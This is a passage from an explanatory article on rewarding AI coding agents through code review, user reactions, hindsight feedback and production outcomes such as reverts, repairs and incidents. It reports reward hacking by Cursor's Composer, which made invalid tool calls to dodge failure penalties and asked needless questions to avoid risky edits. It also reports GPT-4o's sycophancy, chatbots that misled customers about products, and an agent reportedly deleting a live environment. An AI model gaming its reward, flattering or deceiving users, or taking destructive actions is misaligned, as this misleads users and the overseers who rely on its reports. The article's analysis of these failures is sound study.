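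The developer who started the agent is well placed to judge whether it did as asked, but a reward based on that judgment will miss mistakes in the request itself. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's comments on agents' pull requests often steer the agent instead of evaluating the code. For example, "now update the documentation" is an instruction, and a program that counts it as criticism will get the sign of the reward wrong.

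### Fast and slow approvals

The time before a merge is an unreliable sign of how carefully the reviewer read the code, because it includes time spent waiting. A merge after two days can look more careful than one after two minutes, even if the reviewer spent no longer reading. The shop's reviewer took nine hours but may have spent only ten minutes of them on the code.

As the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study gained experience, their median time to a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Their comments became shorter and fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Yu and colleagues think the pull requests waited longer in a queue and then got less attention. Delay had almost no correlation with approval (0.08, not statistically significant). Nachuma and Zibran, however, found that reviewed pull requests were more likely to be merged when they had waited longer for a first review, which they attribute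 to how projects set their priorities.

It is harder to tell whether the reviewers had become careless. Yu and colleagues point out that those whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, but better code could explain both changes. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents may still have improved, since all of them received updates in 2025. The best evidence for habituation is that approvals tracked each reviewer's own experience much more closely than the calendar date. Even that could reflect justified trust, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality to distinguish trust from carelessness.

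These results don't necessarily conflict with the growing share of agent changes that get reviewed, because more changes can get a review even as each review becomes less thorough.

Review speed also varies with the agent and the project. Codex had the fastest decisions, and Peralta and colleagues saw reviewer involvement in only 1 of its 167 merged pull requests, compared with 29 of 49 for the much slower Copilot. The Codex changes may have been approved without a close reading, or they may have been small, correct and easy to approve. To find out, a study would have to compare fast and slow approvals of similar changes by the same reviewer and then follow the code, including the later maintenance of changes merged without review. None of these studies does this, so giving slow approvals extra weight would be a guess. A specific comment that led to a revision is better evidence that somebody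 read the code than the time taken to approve it.

### Written comments as a richer signal

Unlike a merge label, a review comment usually identifies a specific problem and where it is in the code. The shop's reviewer asked for a clearer name and then merged the change, so a reward of +1 for the merge would reinforce the original unclear name along with the good query. A trainer could in principle use the comment to penalise only the name.

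Comments can also contain knowledge of the project that isn't captured in any test. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) describes an agent that edited documentation in a project called Phoenix. A reviewer suggested highlighting a different existing function, from a file the agent hadn't touched, because it was the more common way to do the job. Of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named something in the project outside the change. The true share is probably higher, since the program that looked for such references misses many. Comments also show what kind of issue a reviewer raised, which a merge label doesn't. In Haider and Zimmermann's analysis of comment themes, which Farrag cites, functional correctness came first, followed by restructuring, documentation and style.

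The simplest use of a review comment is to let the agent act on it. Nachuma and Zibran read 60 pull requests, half of which had been merged. In 32 of the 60, reviewers gave concrete feedback and the agent responded with targeted revisions, and 30 of those 32 were merged. The researchers chose some of the 60 deliberately, so this doesn't show how common such exchanges are. Peralta and colleagues found them in only 7.7% of merged pull requests.

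To train on comments, somebody first has to turn the text into numbers. If a model does this, its mistakes become part of the reward. Some evidence suggests that the extra detail helps. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) compares and grades the attempts that pass the tests, so that one that follows the project's conventions can earn more than one that adds needless complexity. The method moves credit towards the better attempts but keeps the total the same, so two passing attempts with advantages of +0.5 each might end up with +0.7 and +0.3. Compared with pass-or-fail rewards, this raised pass rates late in training on one benchmark, made training more stable, and reduced the steps and tokens the agent used. However, an AI agent assigned the grades, so the experiment doesn't show how well human comments would work.

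Human comments are also scarce. Agarwal and colleagues found that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human-written ones. Farrag cites another study in which most rejected agent pull requests closed without any comments on the code, so the agent often has no explanation of the rejection to learn from. A lack of comments is also ambiguous, because the reviewer may have found nothing wrong or may not have looked. A model trained only on comments would learn mostly from projects whose reviewers write them often.

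## User reactions, and judgement with hindsight

The developer who gives an agent a task usually judges the result before any maintainer sees it. At the online shop, that developer would have opened the order page, watched it load quickly and moved on to the next task. Three weeks later, when customers could not pay, the developer would have judged the edit quite differently.

A developer who judges a change before seeing its results has to guess how it will turn out. Judging it afterwards gives the benefit of hindsight, but most training on human feedback uses the earlier kind of judgement. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that such ratings can mislead when the consequences come later, or when people learn something important only by acting on the advice.

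### Accepting a suggestion

The quickest reaction is a single keypress. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trained the model on these decisions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

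0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the highest reward by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The reward Cursor actually used also depends on the size of the suggestion. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. The improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, as Cursor intended.

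Acceptance is a poor measure of how useful a suggestion is. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing on the acceptance rate can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore also began to count the characters that users accept and then keep. An early version of its new model padded its suggestions with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

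### Cursor's training on live use

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor had extended this approach to Composer, the model behind its agent. They preferred real users because a simulated project can reproduce the computer quite faithfully but not the person directing the agent, and a model playing the user would add errors of its own. (SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, and the product is now called Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.)

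In each five-hour cycle, Cursor turns users' reactions to the current version of its model into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. Most users currently react within an hour of an edit, in time for the next update. The reactions are noisy, and each update needs a large batch of them.

Cursor evaluated an improved version of Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself and doesn't say how many users took part, how uncertain the results are, or how long an edit had to last to count as kept.

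### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking. In one, Composer had to call tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received the penalty for failing.

This can happen even though a discarded example has no direct effect on the weights. Training on the remaining examples makes ordinary failed attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, other actions, including broken calls, become more likely. The effect is strongest on tasks where ordinary attempts usually fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. Du and colleagues leave infrastructure failures out of training, which carries the same risk if the agent can cause those failures.

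In the other case, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward encouraged them even when they weren't useful, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward. The Tab model also earned nothing for staying silent, but silence was often the right choice there, whereas a developer who asks Composer for a change usually wants it made.

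An agent can also score better on the A/B test's measures by avoiding risky edits. Suppose 800 of 1,000 requests are routine and 200 are risky, and users keep 90% of the routine edits and 50% of the risky ones, or 82% overall. If the agent asks a question instead of editing in half of the risky cases, users keep 770 of the remaining 900 edits, or 85.6%. That is a relative rise of 4.3%, larger than the rise Cursor measured, even though the edits themselves are no better. Cursor doesn't say whether it ran the test before or after the fix, so it's unclear how much of the improvement might have come from avoiding risky edits.

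Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users object when an agent doesn't help them. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That argument depends mostly on the condition, which doesn't always hold. Composer raised its reward by asking questions that made it less useful, and Cursor found the problem by watching a separate metric.

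### What later messages and edits add

Cursor also uses slower signals to evaluate its agent. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed code that is still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. The company also uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature counts as satisfied, and one who pastes in an error report counts as dissatisfied. Heule and Katz call moving on a strong signal that the agent did its job, but the shop's developer would also have moved on to the next feature.

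Cursor watches several such measures together and looks for consistent movement instead of optimising any single one. This helps against a hack that raises one measure and lowers another, but less against a fault that nobody can see yet, because it won't show up in any of the early measures. Cursor's later training report, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, gives no new results from live training.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as tasks get longer, because users will judge a complete result rather than a single edit. That seems right for faults that are visible in the finished work, such as two parts of a feature that don't fit together. But a user who returns after four hours still can't know whether a billing job that runs at the end of the month will work. Each reaction will also cover many more of the agent's decisions.

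A user's correction can carry more information than a rating because it includes a better answer. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used such corrections to train a code-completion model at Tencent. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the text before and after the cursor. It treats the code between them as unfinished while both pieces of text remain and the programmer keeps working there. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes either piece, the system takes the code left in the gap as the right answer. A language model then trims that code to a length a person can check in seconds, and the completion model is trained to produce it from the original context.

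The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% in production, and performance kept improving with more data. Dong and colleagues call the code that programmers leave behind "irrefutable ground truth", which is too strong, because it is only the code a programmer was content with when they left that part of the file, perhaps minutes later and before running it. Their main result is also an acceptance rate, which may rise simply because the answers were trimmed to something easy to check.

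Written complaints can serve a similar purpose. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the fact that a model often answers better once it has seen the user's next message. For each token yᵢ of the original reply to a conversation x, the method compares the token's probability with and without the follow-up message o:

signal for token i = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

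Suppose a user wanted a yes or a no, got an explanation and complained. If the model gives the first word of the explanation a probability of 0.6 without the complaint in its context and 0.06 with it, the signal for that word is log(0.06/0.6) ≈ −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in similar conversations. The same complaint produces a separate signal for every token in the response. This hindsight is limited to what the user had noticed by the next message.

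### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The ratings therefore contributed to the problem but may not have caused it alone.

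OpenAI learned quickly that people liked the new model. Its automated evaluations and an A/B test with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' reactions. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after seeing the model in wide use, it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

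The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

In its first statement, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That describes the reward fairly, but the case is weaker evidence that later ratings would have been better. Experts had given the correct warning before the release, and the decisive evidence came after two days of wide use. OpenAI has not published a comparison of users' first ratings with their opinions weeks later.

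### Foresight and hindsight as two values

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, set up an experiment in which such a comparison is possible. They study chatbots that advise people on a choice, and define a person's utility as the sum of what they get from the choice over time:

U = Σ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ)

The sum runs from the end of the conversation to some later point. Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is what the person does, r is how much the person values the result, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later results less weight.

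At the end of the conversation, the person doesn't know the true state s and can only estimate how things will go. Let z be the person's state of mind at that point, including what the chatbot has told them. The foresight value averages expected utility over the states that the person believes in, and the hindsight value averages it over the states that a separate model of the world predicts:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the person's beliefs b(s | z)

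hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the world model's beliefs

The state of mind z appears in both formulas because it affects what the person does next, such as which product they buy. In the foresight value alone, z also affects the prediction of how the purchase turns out, so a chatbot can raise that value by making people too optimistic.

For example, suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the options has it. A good purchase is worth 1, a useless one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot claims that one of the televisions has 8K and the customer is 90% sure it does, the purchase has a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but its true value is −1. If the chatbot answers honestly, the customer buys nothing and the value is 0. The lie therefore earns a higher reward than honesty if the reward is based on foresight, but a lower one if it is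 based on hindsight.

### Chatbots trained on each kind of feedback

Liang and colleagues used three settings: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each task offered three options with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the features, but the customer had to ask about them. The true utility was −1 if the chosen option lacked what the customer needed. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 scored 0.77. The researchers also recorded satisfaction on a five-point scale and converted it to a range of −1 to 1 for comparison.

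Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. In the ordinary version, it chose right after the conversations, while in the hindsight version it was first given information on whether the purchase met the customer's requirement.

In the shopping task, a Llama-2-7B chatbot trained on immediate feedback got a satisfaction score of 0.97 but a true utility of −0.71. The simulated customers were very happy with their purchases, most of which did not meet their needs. Training with simulated hindsight lowered the satisfaction score to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18, which is only slightly better than buying nothing. These runs used a method that keeps scoring the chatbot's new answers as it learns. With a method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons, immediate feedback did less harm, and true utility was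 −0.51. The other two settings showed the same pattern.

The effects also carried over to other subjects. On a test of recognising made-up answers, a Llama-3-8B model scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback about shopping, and 58% after training on feedback given with hindsight.

Two hundred people then used two versions of this larger chatbot in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and chose to keep or return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

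| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (item returned) | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen practically no difference between the two chatbots, though knowing one more fact was enough to tell them apart. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

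The purchases were imaginary and a session lasted about five minutes, so participants gave the "later" judgement moments after the first. Both judgements concerned one clear requirement. Judgements from people who had lived with a real outcome for weeks would be harder to interpret, because people forget details and change their minds, and other causes affect the outcome.

### Whether a simulated outcome will do

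The argument for simulated hindsight begins with the claim that an AI system can improve its rating by changing what people expect. The experiments support this for customers who can't check what the chatbot tells them. Users of a coding agent can run the code and look at the page, so they are in the same position as those customers only for things they can't yet see.

A second assumption is that people judge better once they know the outcome. Liang and colleagues prove a version of this for an evaluator who sees what happens for N steps. The error in comparing two policies is then at most a fraction γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference between them. After 20 steps, this bound is 11% with γ = 0.9 but 81% with γ = 0.99. The evaluator therefore has to see enough steps to include the important consequences. A simulation of the first day after the shop's edit would have shown only that the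 page was fast.

Hindsight also has to include the right facts. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that only a $950 model qualified, although a $770 model also had them. The simulated judge received information only about the product the customer bought, so it had no basis for marking the answer down. Similarly, a developer may be pleased with a working fix for years without learning that a much simpler one existed.

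The simulated judge also has to resemble real people. Liang and colleagues compared its choices with the majority choice of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it matched all ten. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a judge that agreed with the majority three times in four would still have about a 6% chance of matching all ten.

Liang and colleagues' most important claim is that the simulator doesn't need to be accurate. They reason that its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts. This holds as long as the simulator isn't given the conversation. If a simulator were given a coding agent's own description of its change, the agent could get a higher reward by describing the change favourably.

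But the errors can still depend on what the AI system recommends. Suppose that adding an index to the shop's table would work out well 60% of the time, and storing a ready-made copy of the order list 80% of the time. If the simulator predicts 95% for the index and 80% for the copy, training will favour the index, even if the agent describes it honestly. This is the kind of systematic error that Egashira and colleagues studied, and more training makes it worse. The mathematical proof doesn't cover this case, because it limits only the error from stopping after N steps and assumes the steps themselves are correct.

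Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by using the small chatbot's own model, instead of the large one, to simulate the outcomes. True utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, so the method can tolerate some inaccuracy. However, the simulation was easy, because whether a television meets a requirement depends on a short list of features. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need a more elaborate simulation.

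Predicting the shop's incident would have required knowing how many rows the billing job writes and how close it already was to its time limit. A language model that reads only the code has neither fact. The shop could instead run the job on a copy of its database and measure how long it takes, but somebody would first have to think of testing that job.

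## Production outcomes: reverts, incidents and later repairs

Once the shop's change went live, the billing job ran against the new index, a case nobody had thought to test. Production exposes code to every customer, scheduled job and spike in load, which is a good reason to think, as Gorinova and colleagues do, that production outcomes are the most accurate evidence of whether a change is good. But somebody has to record those outcomes, usually as reverts, incidents or later repairs, and each kind of record can flag a good change or miss a bad one.

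| Outcome | What happens | Good code gets a bad record when | Bad code gets a clean record when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert | Developers undo the change in the codebase | Plans change | Developers rewrite it without calling that a revert |
| Rollback | Operators return the live system to an earlier version | Another change in the same release caused the fault | The fault appears long after the release |
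| Incident | Someone has to step in to restore the service | The system was already near its limit | Nothing has triggered the fault yet |
| Corrective change | A later change repairs a defect in the code | Someone labels an improvement as a fix | Nobody reports the defect |
| Survival after merge | Merged lines stay unmodified for some time | A new feature builds on them | Nobody uses the code |

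### Reverts and follow-up fixes

Kraishan followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found that 6.1% of OpenAI Codex's were reverted, compared with 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of those written by humans. The other three agents' revert rates did not differ significantly from the human rate. By this measure, Codex looks more than twice as reliable as Devin.

Measuring later repairs instead of reverts reverses the order of the two agents. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that 5.5% of Codex's merged pull requests were repaired by a later pull request within 30 days, compared with 3.7% of Devin's. Both studies drew on the same public collection of agents' work, although this one kept only the more popular projects. Learning from repairs instead of reverts would therefore switch a router's choice from Codex to Devin.

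Some of this may be real, since a team can repair a faulty change instead of reverting it, but some probably comes from the measurement. Kraishan's program took the file that each pull request had changed most and searched its later commits (saved sets of edits) for messages that looked like reverts. It can count a revert of somebody else's change to that file, and it misses changes that people undo without saying so. Neither set of rates accounts for the different tasks people give different agents.

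Repairs are also easy to misidentify. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first looked for later bug fixes that edited any of the same files, and found them for 22.9% of the agents' merged pull requests. They then used a language model, which they had checked against human judgements, to compare the changes, and only 4.5% of all the merged pull requests counted as repaired. If a reward penalised an agent whenever somebody fixed a bug in the same file within a month, about four in five of the penalties would be wrong.

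The researchers compared agents' changes with human changes from the same projects and period. Agents' changes needed a verified repair 3.68% of the time, compared with 2.34% for human changes. Within projects that had both kinds of change, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the repairs came within a week, so this outcome is often known not much later than the result of a slow review.

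The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the repairs. If a repair lowers the reward for the original change, an agent can get a higher reward by not fixing its own mistakes.

### How long merged code survives

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 public projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They recorded when a later commit changed or deleted each line, and classified the purpose of that commit.

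A hazard ratio compares the rates at which agent-written and human-written lines change. If 1% of the human-written lines that are still untouched change in a given week, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means that 1.5% of the untouched agent-written lines change that week. For all modifications combined, the hazard ratio was 1.11, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.45. Because that interval includes 1, the data don't show whether agents' code changes sooner or later than human code.

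The difference was clearer for corrective changes. Xia and Miller give two estimates of it, because a line that somebody rewrites for a new feature can no longer receive a bug fix, and their two models treat such lines differently. A Cox model, which stops counting the line once it has changed, gives a hazard ratio of 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). A Fine-Gray model, which keeps it in the count as a line that never got a fix, gives 1.46 (1.02 to 2.08). The 46% higher rate in their summary and the 49% that later work quotes therefore describe the same lines. Both intervals run from just above 1 to just above 2, so the true rate could be anywhere from slightly higher to about double.

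Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines, a small absolute difference. But when agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher.

Xia and Miller also looked for project characteristics associated with more maintenance of agents' code. The strongest was the share of pull requests merged without review. Each additional ten percentage points was associated with a modification rate about 6% higher, relative to human code. This figure covers modifications of every kind, including new features, so it does not establish that review prevents bugs. The estimate barely reached statistical significance, and all six characteristics in the model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

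### Eighty-eight analyses of the same lines

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such results depend on the method. They took 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects and measured survival in 22 ways. They used each method across all projects and also only within projects that had both agent and human code. They ran 88 analyses in total, half for Devin, which takes over whole tasks, and half for four agents as a group, which developers supervise more closely.

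Results can depend on whether a study counts lines or pull requests. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab's earlier *Will It Survive?* (2026) gives an example with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The share of code that changed is 91% if counted by lines but 1% if counted by pull requests. A single pull request also skews Devin's actual record, because it contains 41.7% of Devin's lines and hardly any of them changed. Devin's hazard ratio across projects is 0.90 if every line counts equally and 1.19 if every pull request does.

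Researchers also have to choose whether to treat lines of code as independent evidence. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines. That was one decision, so it shouldn't count as 128 observations. Clustering by project treats lines from the same project as related, which widens the margin of error. Rahman and colleagues found that treating 644,177 lines as independent made the margin about 50 times too narrow. A study that clusters by project would need about 2,500 times as much data to get a margin that narrow.

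In comparisons across projects, the researchers found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 analyses when they treated lines as independent. When they accounted for clustering, they found this in only 3, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random. Within projects, they found no difference in any of the 22 analyses. But only 31 projects had both kinds of code, so these comparisons could have detected only a hazard ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13.

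Results were more consistent for the supervised agents, whose code lasted longer than human code in 42 of 44 analyses. Only 24 of these differences were statistically significant after accounting for clustering, and most of the effect came from GitHub Copilot. Longer survival doesn't prove quality, because developers also change good code when they extend it.

Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's comparison of corrective changes on their own data. The hazard ratio was 0.68 when they identified bug fixes with keyword rules and 1.37 when they used language models. Neither was statistically significant. The keyword rules were much less accurate than the language models, which agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other. For example, the rules counted the restyling commit as a bug fix because its message began with "fix:". Xia and Miller's classifier,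 which combines rules with a language model, had agreed closely with human labels on 100 commits, so keyword errors probably don't explain their result.

On balance, agents' code seems to need somewhat more repair than human code. Two studies with different data and methods found this, but the evidence is not strong. After correcting for classifier errors, Rahman and colleagues found that bug fixes made up about 24% of the commits modifying agent code and about the same share of those modifying human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found mostly no significant difference in how often agent and human pull requests introduced bugs, although it identified bug fixes by keywords.

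### What the public record shows about incidents

Public projects at least leave a trail of later repairs. Incidents mostly happen inside companies, and the evidence about them is weaker.

Much of the evidence on production outcomes comes from surveys. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes one in which four in five organisations reported outages caused by AI-written code. The blog post *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites a New Relic survey of 200 engineering leaders, in which 78% reported more production incidents traceable to AI-written code, while 94% rated such code better than human code at the time of review. If both opinions are right, reviewers are missing the faults that cause incidents. But incidents would also rise if agents produced more changes of the same quality, and, as paddo points out, the survey doesn't link any reviewed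 change to its later failure.

The usual way to allow for volume is the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a failure in production. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) estimates from a simulation that AI-written code would raise this rate from 1.8% to 3.2% in a highly capable team, though the result depends on the simulation's assumptions. In another of its scenarios, the rate improved mainly because the team made smaller, more frequent releases, while failures per week fell by only 5%. An agent rewarded for lowering this rate could therefore improve its score by splitting up its work.

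Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025, after it deleted and recreated part of its environment. Amazon disputed the account and blamed people, not AI. If the report is right, the agent caused harm by acting on a live system, and a record of reverted pull requests or surviving lines of code would not show that harm.

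An outage at Microsoft on 12 November 2026 shows how late a fault can appear, although the company said that AI agents had nothing to do with it (Woodruff, *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, 2026). The defect came from an update in July (Constantin, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, 2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that three conditions together triggered it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak. Without the defect, the servers would have coped with all three. The newer production servers were also more vulnerable than those in the test labs (iTnews, *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*).

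A learner that followed changes for 90 days, as Kraishan did, would have recorded the July update as a success. Failure rates also don't measure how large each failure is, and a single bad deployment at a company like Amazon can affect millions of customers (Fortune, 2026).

### How many changes a comparison needs

Even with perfect records, rare outcomes make slow teachers. Suppose a team wants to know which of two models causes fewer incidents. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of changes it needs from each model is approximately

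n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. For incident rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196)/0.0001 ≈ 2,300 changes per model. The 4,600 changes from both models would contain only about 69 incidents.

The table applies the formula to several outcomes. The last column shows how long the shop's router would need to collect the changes at two tasks an hour, if it split its tasks evenly between two models and every task ended in a merge. This time excludes the wait for the outcomes.

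| Outcome | Rates | Changes per model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests | 60% and 70% | 350 | 2 weeks |
| Verified repair within 30 days | 2.34% and 3.68% | 2,550 | 15 weeks |
| Incident, recorded perfectly | 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 14 weeks |
| Incident, when half go unrecorded | 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 | 28 weeks |
| Incident, when 2% of changes also get blamed wrongly | 3% and 4% | 5,300 | 32 weeks |

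The comparison of test results isn't quite fair, since a difference of ten percentage points is easier to detect than a difference of one. But any company would want to know if one model caused twice as many incidents as another. New models may arrive every six weeks, though, and imperfect records at least double the time needed to detect such a difference.

The rarity of incidents is an even bigger obstacle to training. Suppose a team could run eight attempts at the same task in production, each with a 1% chance of an incident. 92% of such groups would have no incident, so the group-comparison method would get no training signal from them.

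### Advertising, where outcomes are plentiful

Training on real outcomes can work when there are enough of them, as in advertising. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of advertisers' text, for Meta, Facebook's parent company. The reward was based on how often people click.

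Advertisers had long run ads with several versions of the text but the same image, title and target audience. The researchers paired these texts and marked the one with more clicks per view as better. They used the pairs to train a reward model, which scores a new text by how well it is likely to do. AdLlama then learned to write texts that scored highly. Its training penalized moving too far from its starting point and, because it tended to write too much, length.

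In a ten-week trial, the researchers randomly gave 34,849 advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model that had only learned to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised click-through by 6.7%, from about 3.1% of views to 3.3%. By the formula above, detecting a difference that small takes about 120,000 observations per group. The shop's router would need 14 years to collect them, but thousands of people may see a single Facebook ad.

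Views of the same advertiser's ads are correlated, as are lines of code in the same project, so the trial's precision depends on the number of advertisers. Given the trial's standard error, the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 13%.

Meta trained AdLlama on clicks, although advertisers care most about purchases. Jiang and colleagues explain that purchases are so sparse that the data are much noisier. As a result, a text that attracts clicks but no sales earns as much reward as one that attracts the same number of clicks and sells. They also trained the model only once, on historical ads, so it never learned from the results of its own texts.

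Software teams lack Facebook's volume, and they also lack its ability to compare alternatives side by side. An advertiser can run five texts at once and see which does best, but the shop merged only one version of its query, so it will never know how another would have performed at the end of the month.

### Staged rollout and rollback

Software companies can run a limited version of such a comparison through a staged rollout, also called a canary release. A small share of users gets the new version first, and operators extend it to everyone if nothing goes wrong or roll it back if errors rise. Some changes cannot be undone, as paddo notes, and for those a small first stage is the main protection.

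Releasing a new version to a few customers first limits the harm from a fault but also makes the fault harder to detect. Suppose an online shop handles 20,000 checkouts a day and a new version makes one in 1,000 fail. If every customer gets it at once, about 20 checkouts a day fail. If 1% of customers get it for a day, they make only 200 checkouts. This reduces the expected number of failures a hundredfold, but the chance of seeing even one is 18%. A longer or larger first stage would be more likely to reveal the fault, but more payments would fail.

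A staged rollout also reveals a fault only if something triggers it during the rollout. A week-long rollout of the shop's index would have ended two weeks before the billing job ran. The shop could not have limited the index to 1% of its customers either, because they all share one orders table.

When operators roll back a change, they stop the harm but also stop observing the change's effects. The record then shows that an alarm went off, but not whether the business would have lost ten orders or ten thousand, or whether the change contained another fault that needed more time to appear. If the alarm was false, a good change may be recorded as a failure.

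Rollbacks can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 4% of model A's changes are harmful, but three quarters of these fail immediately and operators roll them back before they cause an incident. Only 2% of model B's changes are harmful, but all of them are slow faults that no early check catches. The recorded incident rate is then 1% for A and 2% for B. This company may be right to route work to A, since most of A's faults do little damage there. But using the same record as a training reward would favour the model that writes harmful changes twice as often. Counting rollbacks as failures would bring A's rate back to 4%, but it would also penalise both models for every false alarm.

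## Attribution: tracing a late outcome to the action behind it

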